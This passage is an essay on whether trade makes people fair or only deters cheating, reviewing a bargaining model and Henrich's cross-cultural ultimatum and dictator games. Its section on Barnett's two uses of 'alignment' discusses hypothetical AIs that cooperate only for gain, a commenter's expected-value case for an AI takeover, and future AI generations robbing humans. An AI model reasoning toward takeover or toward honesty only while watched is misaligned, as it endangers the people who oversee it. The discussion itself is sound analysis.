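This is the best case for calming as a separate benefit of commerce. With r at 10, an agent with a v of 0 trades if its d is at least five-sixths, or about 0.83. Anything that keeps its d at or above that level prevents the seizure without changing its values. Habits of keeping accounts and waiting for payment might do this, and so might a partner who insists on sleeping on a quarrel. An agent that calculates consistently never has the bad evening, so commerce can't improve it in this way.

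### Twenty contracts a day and the last one

The same formula shows why Smith put so much weight on how often people deal with each other. Suppose his merchant and his ambassador both value next year at nine-tenths of this year. The ambassador's next treaty is about forty years off, and 0.9 to the power of 40 is about 0.015, so all his future treaties together add only about 1.5 per cent to the value of the present one. The merchant, at twenty contracts a day, makes perhaps 6,000 in a working year. His next contract is minutes away and counts almost as much as the present one, so his future trade is worth about 57,000 contracts. If one exposed fraud would end that trade, the fraud would have to bring in about 57,000 times the profit on an ordinary contract to be worthwhile.

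Smith's merchant therefore needs no conscience, and the ambassador may have as much conscience as the merchant and still cheat more often.

But repeated dealing has a well-known weakness in the last round. Suppose the merchant and his partner both know that they will deal exactly ten times. In the tenth round, a calculating merchant has no future trade to protect, so he will seize the goods for a gain of 60 rather than trade for a profit of 10. His partner can work this out and will refuse to put goods within his reach in that round. That makes the ninth round the last, and the same reasoning applies to it, then to the eighth, and so on back to the first. Two calculating agents who are certain of the end date and of each other's reasoning may never start trading.

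The usual way around this problem is to assume that nobody knows which round is the last. The discount factor can represent this uncertainty as well as impatience. An agent that cares about the next round as much as this one, but thinks there is a one in ten chance that it won't happen, also has a d of 0.9. The 0.9 in the table could therefore describe a very patient agent in an uncertain business. If the agent then learns that the business will close on Friday, its d falls to zero, however patient it is.

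If a partner knows that the agent is fair-minded enough not to seize the goods in the last round, the partner can safely deal in that round too, and the backward reasoning never begins. The fair-minded agent in the table doesn't meet this condition when r is 10. In the last round it compares a profit of 10 with a seizure worth 30 and takes the goods. It would leave them alone only if v were −50 or lower.

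### How to tell deterrence from character

At an r of 10, the calculating agent and the fair-minded agent act identically in every round, so even a thousand honest deals on those terms are no evidence of which one you are dealing with. They behave differently only when deterrence fails, because cheating is unobserved, the deal is the last one, or cheating has become newly profitable.

In the unobserved case, seizure no longer ends the trade. Suppose the agent can skim 60 from its partner's account, still collect the round's ordinary profit, and keep trading next month as before. The calculating agent skims because doing so doesn't put the trade at risk. The fair-minded agent with a v of −30 skims too, because it still comes out 30 ahead. It would need a v of −60 or lower to refuse.

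A large enough gain therefore outweighs a scruple, and a test can reveal the scruple only if it offers the right amount. In the last round, with r at 10, a calculating agent seizes anything worth more than 10, and an agent with a v of −30 seizes anything worth more than 40. A tester who offers 25 will see the difference, but if the offer is 60, both agents will take it and the tester may wrongly conclude that neither has any scruples. The newly profitable case works the same way. If trade continues and is worth 100, both agents resist a gain of 90 and give in to a gain of 150, and they differ only between 100 and 130. Some people won't cheat for any gain, so their v is in effect minus infinity, but offering them small sums can't establish this.

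Testing an agent in the unobserved case is also difficult because the agent must believe that nobody is looking. Suppose the calculating agent thinks its partner may notice the skimming and end the trade. Future trade is worth 90 to it, so it stays honest if it puts the chance of discovery at two in three or more. For a more patient agent, with a d of 0.99, future trade is worth 990, and a suspected chance of about 6 per cent is enough to keep it honest. A patient agent with a little suspicion can therefore behave just like an agent with integrity. This makes careful calculators harder to test, although they are the agents partners would most like to be sure about.

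Smith's own examples include some results of this kind. Everyone in the market knew which stockjobbers had defaulted, so we can't tell whether they paid on time because of deterrence or character. They also cheated by spreading false rumours, which is closer to an unobserved case. Similarly, Prussian soldiers deserted after dark. These anecdotes from Smith's lectures favour deterrence, though they hardly prove that nobody in a commercial country had genuine character.

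### Wanting something that trade supplies

An agent that already calculates doesn't need commerce to calm it, but deterrence can still work on it. Deterrence may work better than on a passionate agent, because a calculating agent foresees the loss and stops at a lower r. But a calculating agent need not want material gain, and r in the model is profit as the agent itself values it. If its partner can sell it nothing it wants, r is zero, and the agent will seize whenever g + v is above zero.

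Suppose a calculating prince wants only to stamp out a rival religion. He doesn't value pepper and silk in themselves, but he may still value trade because its taxes pay for his regiments, so he will protect his merchants for as long as he needs the money. Yet each year of trade also brings him closer to being able to win his war, and the gain from seizure becomes large enough to act on. Deterrence depends on r and g staying in the right proportion, and trade itself may change that proportion.

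Smith stated the condition when he described the language of bartering as "Give me what I want, and you shall have what you want." He thought only humans bartered. He attributed the apparent agreement between two greyhounds running down a hare only to "a concurrence of the same passions", since both dogs want the hare. A baker and his customer want different things, and each gets what he wants by supplying what the other wants.

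### Two uses of "alignment"

Greyhounds and bakers cooperate for different reasons, and people who work on AI safety have drawn much the same distinction. In *Clarifying two uses of "alignment"*, Barnett (2024) starts from the researcher Paul Christiano's definition, under which an AI is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. The AI might be doing so because it is trading with the operator for mutual benefit, or because it shares the operator's values and wants the same result.

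The example of trade is a "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI whose only aim is to have as many paperclips as possible. A person hires it, it does the work properly, and it spends its wage on paperclips. Both are better off, although the AI cares nothing for the person. This AI is the model's calculating agent, with r counted in paperclips. The trade works only if the AI can buy paperclips, and some aims are harder to supply. One commenter on the post imagined a world where people have capped the temperature and an AI strongly prefers a hotter planet, which it could not buy with any honest wage.

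Barnett thinks trade could do much to keep AIs peaceful. If AIs could own property and sell their labour under the law, a very able one would earn very high wages and could buy what it wanted without a coup. An attempt to seize power might fail and bring punishment, and each ally the plotters recruit makes it easier to expose. Apart from a suggestion that AIs would inherit human norms and legal traditions, these are arguments from deterrence, which can fail when the prize is large enough. The commenter with the hot planet also supposed that an AI could get 10¹⁸ paperclips by lawful trade and 10²² by taking over the world. A takeover with only a 10 per cent chance of success would then yield 10²¹ on average, a thousand times more than trade. Barnett replied that there was no reason to expect such figures, since the United States does better by trading with small nations than by invading them.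 That is a fair answer for the present proportions of r and g, but it doesn't show that they will last.

Barnett also argues that newer models will make today's AIs obsolete, so each generation has a reason to uphold a norm against robbing the old and weak, humans included, because it will eventually be old and weak itself. One reader objected that a single thief hardly weakens the norm and so may as well steal. Barnett answered that laws deal with single thieves, and that the norm is there to stop AIs from jointly deciding to take everything from people. The last-round problem seems harder to answer. Some generation may learn to build successors that reliably share its values, and it would then have nothing to fear from old age and no selfish reason to respect the norm.

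Several readers also disputed the vocabulary. One wanted to call an AI "misaligned" if it cooperates only for its own advantage, however well it behaves, and "aligned" only if it wants what its designer intended as an end in itself. Barnett accepted that as a reasonable definition but pointed out that it makes most people misaligned with each other. A restaurant cook, for example, makes a diner's meal without sharing the diner's values.

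The character change that defenders of commerce might have hoped for doesn't exactly fit either of Barnett's uses. It requires more than trade, because the agent must stay honest even when it could gain by being dishonest, but much less than shared values. A Dutch merchant who gives an exact account to a Catholic customer may think the man's religion is false and dislike his taste in cloth. In one reader's example, a father may drive his son to a political rally because he believes in the cause, or only because he loves his son. The merchant needs neither motive, but he must care more about keeping his side of a bargain than about whatever he could gain by breaking it.

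## Do people who live by markets treat strangers more fairly?

A calculating merchant and a fair-minded one may behave alike for years, because they differ only when they could take more without consequences. Since the 1990s anthropologists have set up such situations by giving people about a day's wage and asking them to share it with somebody who will never learn who they are. On average, people who buy most of their food offer more than people who grow, gather or hunt it. Joseph Henrich, the anthropologist who started this work, thinks markets are part of the reason, but he doesn't think trade simply makes each trader gentler.

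### A surprise in the Amazon

In 1995 Henrich was a graduate student in Los Angeles, trying to understand why he saw so little cooperation among the Machiguenga, who farm small clearings in the Peruvian Amazon. Ensminger and Henrich (2014), in *Introduction, Project History, and Guide to the Volume*, recall that he heard about the ultimatum game in a seminar and took it to a Machiguenga village that summer.

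In the ultimatum game, one player (the proposer) receives a sum of money and offers part of it to another (the responder). If the responder accepts, each keeps their share, and if the responder refuses, neither gets anything. They play once and never learn each other's identity. A responder who cares only about money will accept any offer above zero, so a proposer who also cares only about money, and expects this, will offer the smallest amount possible.

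In the ultimatum game, university students usually offer between 40 and 45 per cent on average, and they reject offers of 20 per cent about half the time. The Machiguenga offered 26 per cent on average, most often 15 per cent, and refused only one offer. Henrich (2000) worried that he had designed the game badly, so he tried it on graduate students in Los Angeles with $160 at stake, and all but one split the money evenly. He concluded that if the Machiguenga result held up elsewhere, economists would have to reconsider their assumption that all humans make economic decisions in the same way.

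*"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) reports ultimatum games in fifteen small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. Average offers ran from about a quarter of the stake to 58 per cent in Lamalera, an Indonesian village of whale hunters, where the stake was worth ten days' wages. At least half of the proposers in every society offered more than the minimum. Players often seemed to treat the games like something they already knew. Lamalera's crews divide each whale into fixed shares for the harpooner, the sailmaker and many others. Orma herders in Kenya named a related game, in which people pay into a common fund, after the *harambee*, a village collection for a road or a school.

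To explain the differences, the fieldworkers ranked their societies by standing in a line. Each compared the people he or she had studied with those studied by the neighbours on either side, and they swapped places until nobody needed to move. They did this once for how much each society traded in markets and again for how much its economy depended on cooperation outside the family. The team averaged the market ranking with rankings for settlement size and political complexity. This combined ranking and the cooperation ranking together accounted for 47 per cent of the variation in average offers.

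The averaging was sensible, because the market ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with political complexity. But it also means that we can't tell from the first round whether trade mattered or whether life in a larger, more organized society did.

### Three games and 2,148 people

Henrich and the economic anthropologist Jean Ensminger organized a second round to fix such problems. *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (2010) reports games with 2,148 people in fifteen populations, ten of them new. Fieldworkers now followed the same scripts, chose adults at random and tested whether the adults understood the rules. The stake everywhere was one day's local wage. The team measured market integration as the percentage of its calories that a household bought, averaged over each community, instead of ranking societies by judgment.

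They used three games. The simplest is the dictator game, in which one player divides the money and the other has to accept the split, so a player who cares only about money gives nothing.

The ultimatum game was as before, except that responders said in advance which offers they would accept, from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten.

The third-party punishment game adds an onlooker to the dictator game. Suppose the stake is $100 and the first player keeps $90 and gives the second player $10. The onlooker has $50 and can spend $10 to take $30 from the first player, who is then left with $60. The onlooker gains nothing by this, so only someone who cares about more than money would do it.

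Ensminger and Henrich give average offers for most of the sites. The table shows twelve of them, from the least to the most market-integrated.

| Population | Calories bought (%) | Dictator offer (%) | Ultimatum offer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadza foragers, Tanzania | 0 | 26 | 26 |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | 1 | 41 | 44 |
| Tsimane', Bolivia | 7 | 26 | 27 |
| Yasawa islanders, Fiji | 21 | 35 | 39 |
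| Shuar, Ecuador | 22 | 35 | 37 |
| Sursurunga, Papua New Guinea | 24 | 41 | 51 |
| Dolgan and Nganasan, Siberia | 63 | 37 | 43 |
| Samburu herders, Kenya | 69 | 40 | 35 |
| Isanga villagers, Tanzania | 70 | 36 | 38 |
| Sanquianga fishing villages, Colombia | 82 | 47 | 48 |
| Factory workers in Accra, Ghana | 100 | 42 | 44 |
| Rural Missouri, United States | 100 | 47 | 48 |

Across all fifteen populations, the correlation between market integration and average offers in the dictator game was 0.72, so market integration accounted for about half the variation in those offers. In regressions that controlled for age, sex, education, income, wealth, household size and community size, a rise of 20 percentage points in the share of calories bought was associated with offers about 2 to 3.4 percentage points higher, depending on the game.

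Offers in the dictator game rise unevenly with the share of food people buy, which a single correlation doesn't show. The Isanga villagers buy three times as much of their food as the Shuar but offered only one point more. Apart from the two populations in Papua New Guinea, most of the difference in offers is between people who buy almost no food and everyone else, with a smaller rise among those who buy the most.

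The most quoted result compares a society that buys no food and has a local religion with one that buys all its food and follows Christianity or Islam. Predicted offers in the second were about 23 points higher in the dictator game, 20 in the ultimatum game and 11 in the third-party punishment game. These figures combine the effects of markets and religion. Markets account for 17 of the points in the dictator game but only about 10 in the ultimatum game, where religion contributes about the same amount. In the third-party game, nearly all of the difference comes from markets. The evidence for the religious effect is weaker, since 89 per cent of players followed a world religion and the effect on offers vanished when the team allowed for differences between continents. The effect of markets remained. Complete dependence on markets therefore goes with offers roughly 10 to 17 points higher,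 a large difference given that the least generous populations offered about 26.

These regressions explain only 10 to 14 per cent of the variation between individual offers, so we can learn much more from them about the average villager than about any particular one.

### A theory about societies

In the first round, the people who traded most in a given village did not usually make the highest offers. This counts against the obvious explanation that bargaining with strangers every day gives people a taste for treating them fairly. Wage workers offered no more than anyone else in six of the societies studied, with the Orma as the one clear exception. Among the Tsimane' of Bolivia, Henrich and colleagues compared five villages at different distances along the river from the only market town. Offers varied between villages, but the distance to market made no difference.

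In the team's own theory, kinship and repeated favours can hold a small band together, but they give people no reason to be fair to a stranger they will meet only once. Societies that happened to develop norms of fairness towards strangers could trade more cheaply and more often. They grew richer, and their norms spread because they conquered or absorbed their neighbours, or because the neighbours imitated their success. Markets and norms then strengthened each other over thousands of years. People internalize the norms they grow up with, so they come to want to act fairly and no longer do so only from calculation.

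This would be a change in character, but people need not trade to undergo it. A child in Missouri who has never sold anything would absorb the norm from parents and neighbours, while a Machiguenga man who takes a wage job at thirty might not. In an essay for general readers, Henrich notes that offers gradually become more equitable as people grow up and don't reach adult levels until the mid-twenties. He thinks people acquire such motives by watching others, especially the skilled, successful and prestigious. Adam Smith's remark that a nation of merchants brings probity into fashion is closer to this theory than anything Montesquieu wrote about commerce.

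The economist Abigail Barr's study in Accra is a small test of whether childhood matters. All her players worked in manufacturing firms in the city, but some had grown up in the countryside. Those born in a city made higher offers in all three games, which is consistent with an effect of childhood, but the difference was statistically clear only in the ultimatum game.

The theory relies on punishment as well as good motives. In a village of 50, everybody hears about a cheat, but gossip works badly in a town of 5,000, so the researchers expected larger communities to depend more on people who will pay to punish unfairness. They found this in both games that allowed punishment. In their model, the most common minimum acceptable offer rose from zero in a community of 50 to half the stake in one of 5,000. Market integration had no consistent effect on willingness to punish. People in big market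 societies may therefore be fair partly because they are deterred by others who are ready to punish unfairness.

### Fairness or fear?

A proposer in the ultimatum game might offer 45 per cent out of fairness, or because he expects the responder to reject an offer of 20 per cent. In the first round of studies, Henrich and colleagues used actual rejections to calculate which offer would have earned proposers the most money. Average offers were above this figure in every society where they could calculate it, though in about half the cases the gap could have been due to chance.

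A dislike of risk doesn't plausibly explain the offers made by the Shona farmers of Zimbabwe. The team calculated that the farmers would have to value an even chance of nine dollars at only four cents, and no one that cautious could run a farm. But people who don't know how often others reject low offers might assume the worst and offer just enough to be safe. The team concedes that this would account for the high offers in several societies.

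The dictator game avoids the problem because nobody can reject anything, and it gave the strongest association with markets. In the other two games, the effect of markets did not change when Henrich and colleagues accounted for local readiness to punish. Fear of the other players is therefore not a good explanation of the pattern.

Players might still worry about the researcher, who in the standard version learns what each of them gave. Ensminger and the anthropologist Carolyn Lesorogol ran a double-blind dictator game, in which even the researcher couldn't find out. The Orma and the Samburu gave as much as before. Secrecy made more difference in rural Missouri, and in the Colombian fishing villages a version with sealed envelopes lowered the most common offer from 50 to 40 per cent. The Colombians and the Missourians were among the most market-integrated people in the study, and in both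 places the researcher shared the players' nationality. So some of their fairness, though not most of it, depended on the researcher being able to see what they gave.

A day's wage is also a modest temptation. In ultimatum games elsewhere, raising the stake to three months' income hardly changed the offers, but a proposer in that game has more to lose from a rejection when the stake is high. Someone who secretly gives away half a day's wage has a scruple about keeping it, but we can't tell from that whether the scruple would survive an offer of a year's wages. The player also hasn't promised anyone anything, so keeping the whole sum is ungenerous but not fraudulent.

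### Hostile gifts

The Au of Papua New Guinea bought about 1 per cent of their calories and offered 41 per cent of the stake in the dictator game, almost as much as the factory workers in Accra. They had already been an exception in the first round, so the team added a second population from the same country, the Sursurunga, to test the exception, and they turned out to be one too. Leaving out the Sursurunga raises the correlation between market integration and dictator offers from 0.72 to 0.76, and leaving out the Au instead raises it to 0.84. The team had some reason to leave one out, since two populations from New Guinea are too many in a world sample of fifteen, but leaving out the Sursurunga discards the result of that test.

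Both peoples also rejected high offers. The Sursurunga refused even an equal split 28 per cent of the time. The fieldworkers attribute this to local gift-giving customs, in which an unsolicited gift brings the giver prestige and puts the receiver in debt. Alexander Bolyanatz, an anthropologist who worked with the Sursurunga, describes aggressive giving as "an unfriendly, even somewhat hostile act" that can humiliate a rival in public. The game was anonymous, so offers could not serve that purpose, and the players were presumably following a habit that made sense outside the game.

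If this is right, the New Guinea results are weaker evidence against the theory of market norms than they first seem, because the high offers there came from something other than fairness to strangers. But they also make the games a less reliable measure of character. An offer of 41 per cent may come from fairness in Accra and from rivalry among the Au, and we can't identify the motive from the size of the offer alone.

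### Who is the stranger?

Both players in these games came from the same community, so they weren't really strangers either, though they didn't know which member of it they were dealing with. In a Hadza camp of about forty people, the unknown partner was someone the player ate with. The researchers hoped that anonymity and cash would make players apply their rules for dealing with outsiders, but some players may have thought of their neighbours instead, or found the situation baffling.

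Sircar, Turley and colleagues (2018), in *Know your neighbor*, ran the ultimatum game with 632 villagers in Sierra Leone and told some of them who the other player was. Proposers offered more when they knew who the receiver was. Low anonymous offers are therefore a poor guide to how people treat each other in ordinary village life. *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation* reports that earlier studies in small-scale societies found little match between anonymous games and real cooperation. In a commentary on *The weirdest people in the world?* (2010), an article by Henrich and two colleagues, the psychologists Nicolas Baumard and Dan Sperber similarly warned that the more artificial an experiment is, the greater the risk of misreading differences between societies.

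These criticisms mainly weaken the claim that the Tsimane' are less fair than Missourians. The Tsimane' may be less fair only in situations that they rarely meet and Missourians meet every day. The theory is less affected, because it predicts that people without market norms will be stingy specifically towards someone they can't place, and may be very generous to people they know.

### Villages and neighbourhoods

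The second round treated each population as having its own norms, but sampled only one or two communities from some of them. This is a problem if villages of the same people differ from each other. The anthropologists Shakti Lamba and Ruth Mace, in *The evolution of fairness* (2012), tested whether they do with ultimatum games in 21 villages of the Pahari Korwa, a people of central India. They found no shared standard. According to The Dish's *What's Fair Is Fair* (2014), an even split was the most common offer overall, but people in some villages offered about 30 per cent and in others as much as 70. Offers and responses were also not correlated, although they should be if everyone knew what counted as fair. Lamba and Mace suggest that people respond to their local surroundings rather than to a norm that the whole ethnic group passes down.

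Differences between villages would normally weaken a correlation with market integration rather than create one. With only fifteen populations, though, a few unusual villages could change the result a lot, and the team's uncertainty range for the correlation of 0.72 is 0.4 to 1. Henrich's team can also reply that a village may share norms as easily as a whole people does, which is why they averaged market integration over communities. But the more local the norms are, the less the results support the idea that whole societies grew large and rich by adopting them.

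*Variation in Cooperative Behaviour within a Single City* (Nettle, Colléony and Cockerill, 2011) reports on dictator games played in two neighbourhoods of Newcastle upon Tyne, one affluent and one deprived. People in the affluent neighbourhood gave away nearly half the stake on average, and those in the deprived one about a tenth. Presumably nearly everyone in both places buys all their food. University students also live entirely by markets, yet they typically give 20 to 30 per cent in the dictator game, and their most common gift is nothing. So people can depend completely on markets and still offer much less than Hadza foragers do. If markets do encourage fairness, other conditions must also be present, and poverty or insecurity may undo the effect.

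### Which came first?

The games can't rule out the possibility that people who are already fair to strangers are the ones who succeed at trade. Henrich's team had said of the first round that they had no way of knowing the direction of cause. But on the day the 2010 study appeared, the American magazine Reason covered it under the title *Science Shows That Markets Make People Fairer*.

Oromo herders in Ethiopia have little choice about how close they live to a market, because customary rights tie them to particular land. Henrich's essay describes a study of them by the economist Devesh Rustagi. Some groups live a few hours from the nearest market and others a full day away. Those nearer to markets cooperated more with strangers in an economic game, even after Rustagi allowed for wealth, literacy and many other factors. Groups with more cooperators also protected their forests better, so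 in this case the game did reflect behaviour outside it. Since cooperative herders couldn't have moved closer to the market, Henrich concludes that contact with markets probably made people more cooperative. But a market town may also have schools, officials and police, which might explain some of the difference, and the Tsimane' villages near their market town showed no such effect.

Enke (2023), in *Market exposure and human morality*, looked for the same pattern in the folklore of 943 pre-industrial societies. He counted how many of thirty market concepts, such as "money" and "profit", appeared in each society's traditional stories, and did the same for several kinds of moral concept. A society one standard deviation higher on markets scored about 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations higher on cooperation, trust, moral emotions such as guilt, and what Enke calls universalism, an emphasis on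 justice and tolerance relative to family and homeland. The pattern also held between societies less than 100 kilometres apart. It did not appear when he used his measure of education instead of markets, which counts against the idea that markets are merely a proxy for modernization.

To separate cause from effect, Enke used two influences on trade that a society's morals are unlikely to have caused: how close the society was to an ancient trade route and how varied the surrounding landscape was. Varied landscapes encourage trade because forest people and grassland people have more to exchange with each other than with people like themselves. Societies that traded more for these reasons also had more moral concepts in their stories.

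This argument works only if trade routes and landscapes affected morals solely through markets. That is doubtful for trade routes, which also carried preachers. Enke took his distances to the routes from research on how trade helped to spread Islam, and Islam has its own teaching about how to treat strangers. He got similar results using landscape alone, which supports the argument, but a varied landscape that attracts merchants may then attract missionaries too. Counting words is also a crude way to read a story. A tale about a merchant who cheats a trusting widow would raise a society's score for both markets and trust.

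Two other studies rely on neither old stories nor games about dividing money. Delia Baldassarri's nationwide lost-letter experiment in Italy, published in 2020, measured how often people post a stamped letter they find in the street, and market integration accounted for differences between places. Gustav Agneman and Esther Chevrot-Bianco, in *Market Participation and Moral Decision-Making* (2023), compared people within the same Greenland villages, some of whom depended on markets much more than others. Those who took part in markets were less willing to break the rules at an anonymous person's expense, whereas most of Henrich's first round found no such link between individual market exposure and behaviour. But causation may run the other way, since a person known to be honest may find it easier to get a job. An experiment that assigned people to trade at random would be more convincing.

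### What the family loses

Henrich doesn't think market norms make people better in every way. People expect an honest dealer not to cheat a stranger, even to help his brother. In a small-scale society this may look like betrayal, and someone there who makes a low offer to an unknown player may be keeping the money for people he has obligations to. Henrich thinks markets are fragile because loyalty to kin and friends is older than fairness to strangers and comes back as nepotism and corruption.

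The Greenland study found a similar trade-off. People outside the market behaved more honestly when the person affected came from their own village, while market participants treated villagers and outsiders much the same. Enke's universalism score is also relative, so it can rise because a society's stories mention justice more or because they mention family less. Neither finding proves that trade made anyone less generous at home. If it did, the same change that made the Dutch fair to foreigners would also explain Montesquieu's complaint that they sold each other even small kindnesses.

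Among the Hadza, trade with outsiders interfered with loyalty to the group. The anthropologist Frank Marlowe reports that they agreed among themselves to keep neighbouring farmers and herders off their land, but the same people then went to those neighbours to beg and trade.

The Colombian fishing villages are a counterexample. The villagers sell their catch and buy 82 per cent of their food, but when a family comes home with nothing, the neighbours still share what they have. The villages tied with Missouri for the highest dictator offers in the table, and the poorest villagers gave the most.

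## Does trading itself change people's values?

According to a handbook for merchants by Samuel Ricard, first published in 1704 and reissued over the next eighty years, trade makes a proud man "supple, bending and serviceable". He learns to be honest and prudent, and he avoids vice, or at least looks decent in public, because a scandal would damage his credit. Hirschman (1982), in *Rival Interpretations of Market Society*, found no more detailed account of how commerce was supposed to civilise people, and guessed that most writers of the period thought the process too obvious to explain.

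Ricard wrote that a merchant flees vice, "or at least" looks decent for the sake of his credit. Trade has changed his character in the first case but only deterred him in the second. The correlation between markets and fair offers doesn't show which of these effects trade has, so researchers have assigned people to trade, or to something like it, and watched what they do afterwards.

### Income and outgo

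Hirschman contrasts Ricard's view with what he calls the self-destruction thesis, which holds that markets use up morals they can't replace. The economist Fred Hirsch argued this in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). Buyers and sellers rely on each other's honesty, trust and restraint, and Hirsch thought they had inherited these virtues from older societies, where religion supported them. He argued that the virtues weaken as people learn to pursue their own advantage. Joseph Schumpeter had argued in 1942 that capitalism creates a critical frame of mind that destroys the authority of kings and popes and then leads people to attack private property.

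Hirschman reconstructs the reasoning that made this view tempting in the 1970s. Game theorists had studied situations in which everyone ends up worse off if each person follows only their own interest. Since market societies had not collapsed, the argument went, people in them must have been obeying some norm of cooperation. Self-interest could not have produced that norm, so it must be older than the market and threatened by it. But Smith's dealer, who makes twenty contracts a day, cooperates out of self-interest, so a working market doesn't prove that anyone is obeying an inherited norm. The argument also assumes that markets can't create norms, but Ricard said they did.

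Hirschman thought it overwhelmingly likely that both views were true at once, and he saw no more contradiction in this than in a firm having both income and expenses. Through regular trade, people get practice in trusting others and seeing things from their side, but they also learn to calculate in parts of life where they didn't before. A shopkeeper, for example, might learn to be honest with strangers and also start charging relatives interest on loans.

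This is sensible, but on its own it fits any result, and Hirschman admitted that it gives up some predictive power. It becomes more useful if we know which features of trade strengthen morals and which weaken them. Hirschman suggested that one such feature is how far a market is from perfect competition. In a perfectly competitive market, crowds of anonymous buyers and sellers accept the going price and never need to know each other. Social ties can form only where real markets fall short of this ideal, so that people bargain, complain and come back. The sociologist Georg Simmel thought that competition made sellers guess their customers' wishes before the customers knew them, which he said usually only love can do.

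### Twenty minutes of cooperation

In *Habits of Virtue*, Peysakhovich and Rand tested whether people who have learned to cooperate because it pays keep cooperating when it doesn't. They used the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 4 units, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets more than 4 and the other gets nothing. So in any single round, a player gets more by defecting, whatever the other player does.

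The researchers created two environments in a laboratory at Harvard, mainly by changing how long each pair played together. In the cooperative environment, each round had a 7 in 8 chance of leading to another with the same partner, and a player who exploited a cooperator got 5. In the uncooperative one, the chance was 1 in 8 and the exploiter got 6.

The chance of another round works like the discount factor in the trading model. With a chance of 7 in 8, a game lasts eight rounds on average, so two players who keep cooperating each earn an average of 32 units. A player who defects in the first round, and whose partner then defects for the rest of the game, earns 5 units in that round and an average of 7 over the rest, for a total of 12. With a chance of 1 in 8, steady cooperation earns about 4.6 units and defection about 5.1. Most players learned to choose whichever earned more, and the gap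 between the two groups widened with practice.

Everyone then played several games anonymously and only once, so nobody could benefit later from being generous. In the dictator game, people from the cooperative environment gave away 22.7 per cent of the stake and people from the uncooperative one gave 9.5 per cent. In a trust game, where one player can hand money to another who decides how much to return, the cooperative and uncooperative groups returned 33.7 and 22.1 per cent respectively. The difference wasn't due to wealth, because the researchers had adjusted the starting sums and the cooperative group finished the first stage with slightly less money.

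Only 96 people took part, in six sessions, and everyone in a session had the same environment, so one odd session could have skewed the result. But an online version with 237 Americans gave a similar result, 27.4 per cent compared with 16.5. The recipients there had taken no part in the first stage, so the givers weren't repaying former partners.

The experiment had no group that skipped the first stage, so we can't tell whether cooperation made one group kinder (Hirschman's income), defection made the other meaner (his outgo), or both. The effect may also fade quickly. Peysakhovich and Rand mention two other studies in which players moved from repeated games that rewarded cooperation to games that didn't. Cooperation was higher at first but soon fell to almost nothing. They reply that people outside the laboratory receive the treatment every day. That is fair, but it implies that a merchant's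 honesty in one-off deals would last only while most of his other deals still rewarded it.

### People who stop to think

After the games, the participants answered three trick questions. One asked how long 50 printers take to print 50 pages if 10 printers take 10 seconds to print 10 pages. The right answer is 10 seconds, though 50 comes to mind first. The first stage had a clear effect on later generosity among the 65 people who got at least one question wrong, but Peysakhovich and Rand found no statistically clear effect among the 31 who got all three right.

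They had predicted this from what Rand and others call the social heuristics hypothesis, which holds that people turn whatever usually benefits them into a rule of thumb and apply it without checking whether it fits the situation. People who do check will notice that an anonymous game played once has no later consequences for them, and may keep the money.

If the hypothesis is right, habit should have little effect on a calculating agent, which works out every decision afresh. After cooperating through the whole first stage, it would see that the rules had changed and give nothing in the dictator game.

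The evidence for this is only suggestive. Thirty-one people is a small number, and the researchers measured how reflective people were rather than assigning some of them to reflect. People who are good at trick questions may also have taken part in more experiments. Other studies have tried to make people rely on intuition, for instance by rushing them. Some found that this made people more generous, and others found no effect. Reflective people also need not be selfish. Someone who has thought about fairness for years may give half the money away, and she would have no reason to change her mind after twenty minutes of games.

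### The price of a mouse

In 2013 the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech published *Morals and Markets*, which seemed to show that trading makes people worse. Participants in Bonn watched a video of mice being killed with gas, then chose between receiving money and saving a mouse's life. The mice were left over from animal research and were due to be killed, but the researchers bought and looked after any that a participant saved.

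Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral* reports that 46 per cent of the 124 people who decided alone would let the mouse die for €10 or less. Other participants became sellers, each entrusted with a mouse, and bargained with a buyer over how to split €20 if the mouse died. Of these sellers, 72 per cent accepted €10 or less, as did 76 per cent in a larger market with seven buyers and nine sellers. According to the abstract in Faunalytics' *Of Mice And Markets*, the setting made little difference for morally neutral goods, so bargaining did not simply lower every price.

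Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, pointed out that the people who decided alone chose once, whereas the traders played ten rounds. Falk and Szech also classified each seller by the lowest price he would take in any round, so a seller who wavered had ten chances to be classified by a low price.

Bartling and colleagues tested all four combinations in Zurich, with and without a market and with and without repetition, to separate the two effects. Participants' choices affected a leprosy patient in India instead of a mouse. If they took a share of 20 francs, the researchers would not donate the 60 francs that paid for an operation. In a separate group of 62 people, 61 expected others to call taking the money socially inappropriate. The table shows the percentage of participants whose lowest price for taking the money was 10 francs or less. The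 original study also classified participants by their lowest price.

| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No market | 41 | 69 |
| Market | 42 | 75 |

Comparing the top left figure with the bottom right one reproduces Falk and Szech's result almost exactly. But the market made no difference in one round, and the difference of about five points in ten rounds could easily be chance. When the researchers used each person's median price instead of the lowest, the ten-round figure was 57 per cent both with and without a market. That is still higher than 41 per cent, so the effect of repetition didn't depend on using the lowest price.

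Yet the share of people willing to take the money stayed about level from the first round to the tenth, so repetition didn't gradually wear them down. Of the 98 people who decided for ten rounds without a market, 41 named the same price every time, and their choices were just like those of people who decided only once. The other 57 varied their price. In their strictest round they also matched the one-round group, but in their most lenient round nine in ten would take the money. Bartling and colleagues suggest that people feel entitled to a lapse in one round if they behaved well in an earlier one or expect to in the next. Each lapse also had only a one in ten chance of depriving somebody of an operation, because only one round, drawn by lot, would count.

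Peysakhovich and Rand's games and the Zurich experiment both involved repetition but had opposite results. A player who behaved badly in the prisoner's dilemma could expect the same partner to retaliate, while bad behavior in the Zurich experiment harmed a patient thousands of miles away who, like the captives on Celebes, could not refuse or end a deal.

*Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (Bartling, Weber and Yao, 2015) reports an earlier experiment by the Zurich team, in which firms and consumers could trade either a cheap product that harmed an outsider or a more expensive one that didn't. About 45 per cent of the products they traded were harmless, although standard theory predicts that only the cheap one will sell. That share held steady as people gained experience. Trading had not destroyed their concern for others, but more than half of the sales still did harm, and the team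 did not conclude that markets are harmless.

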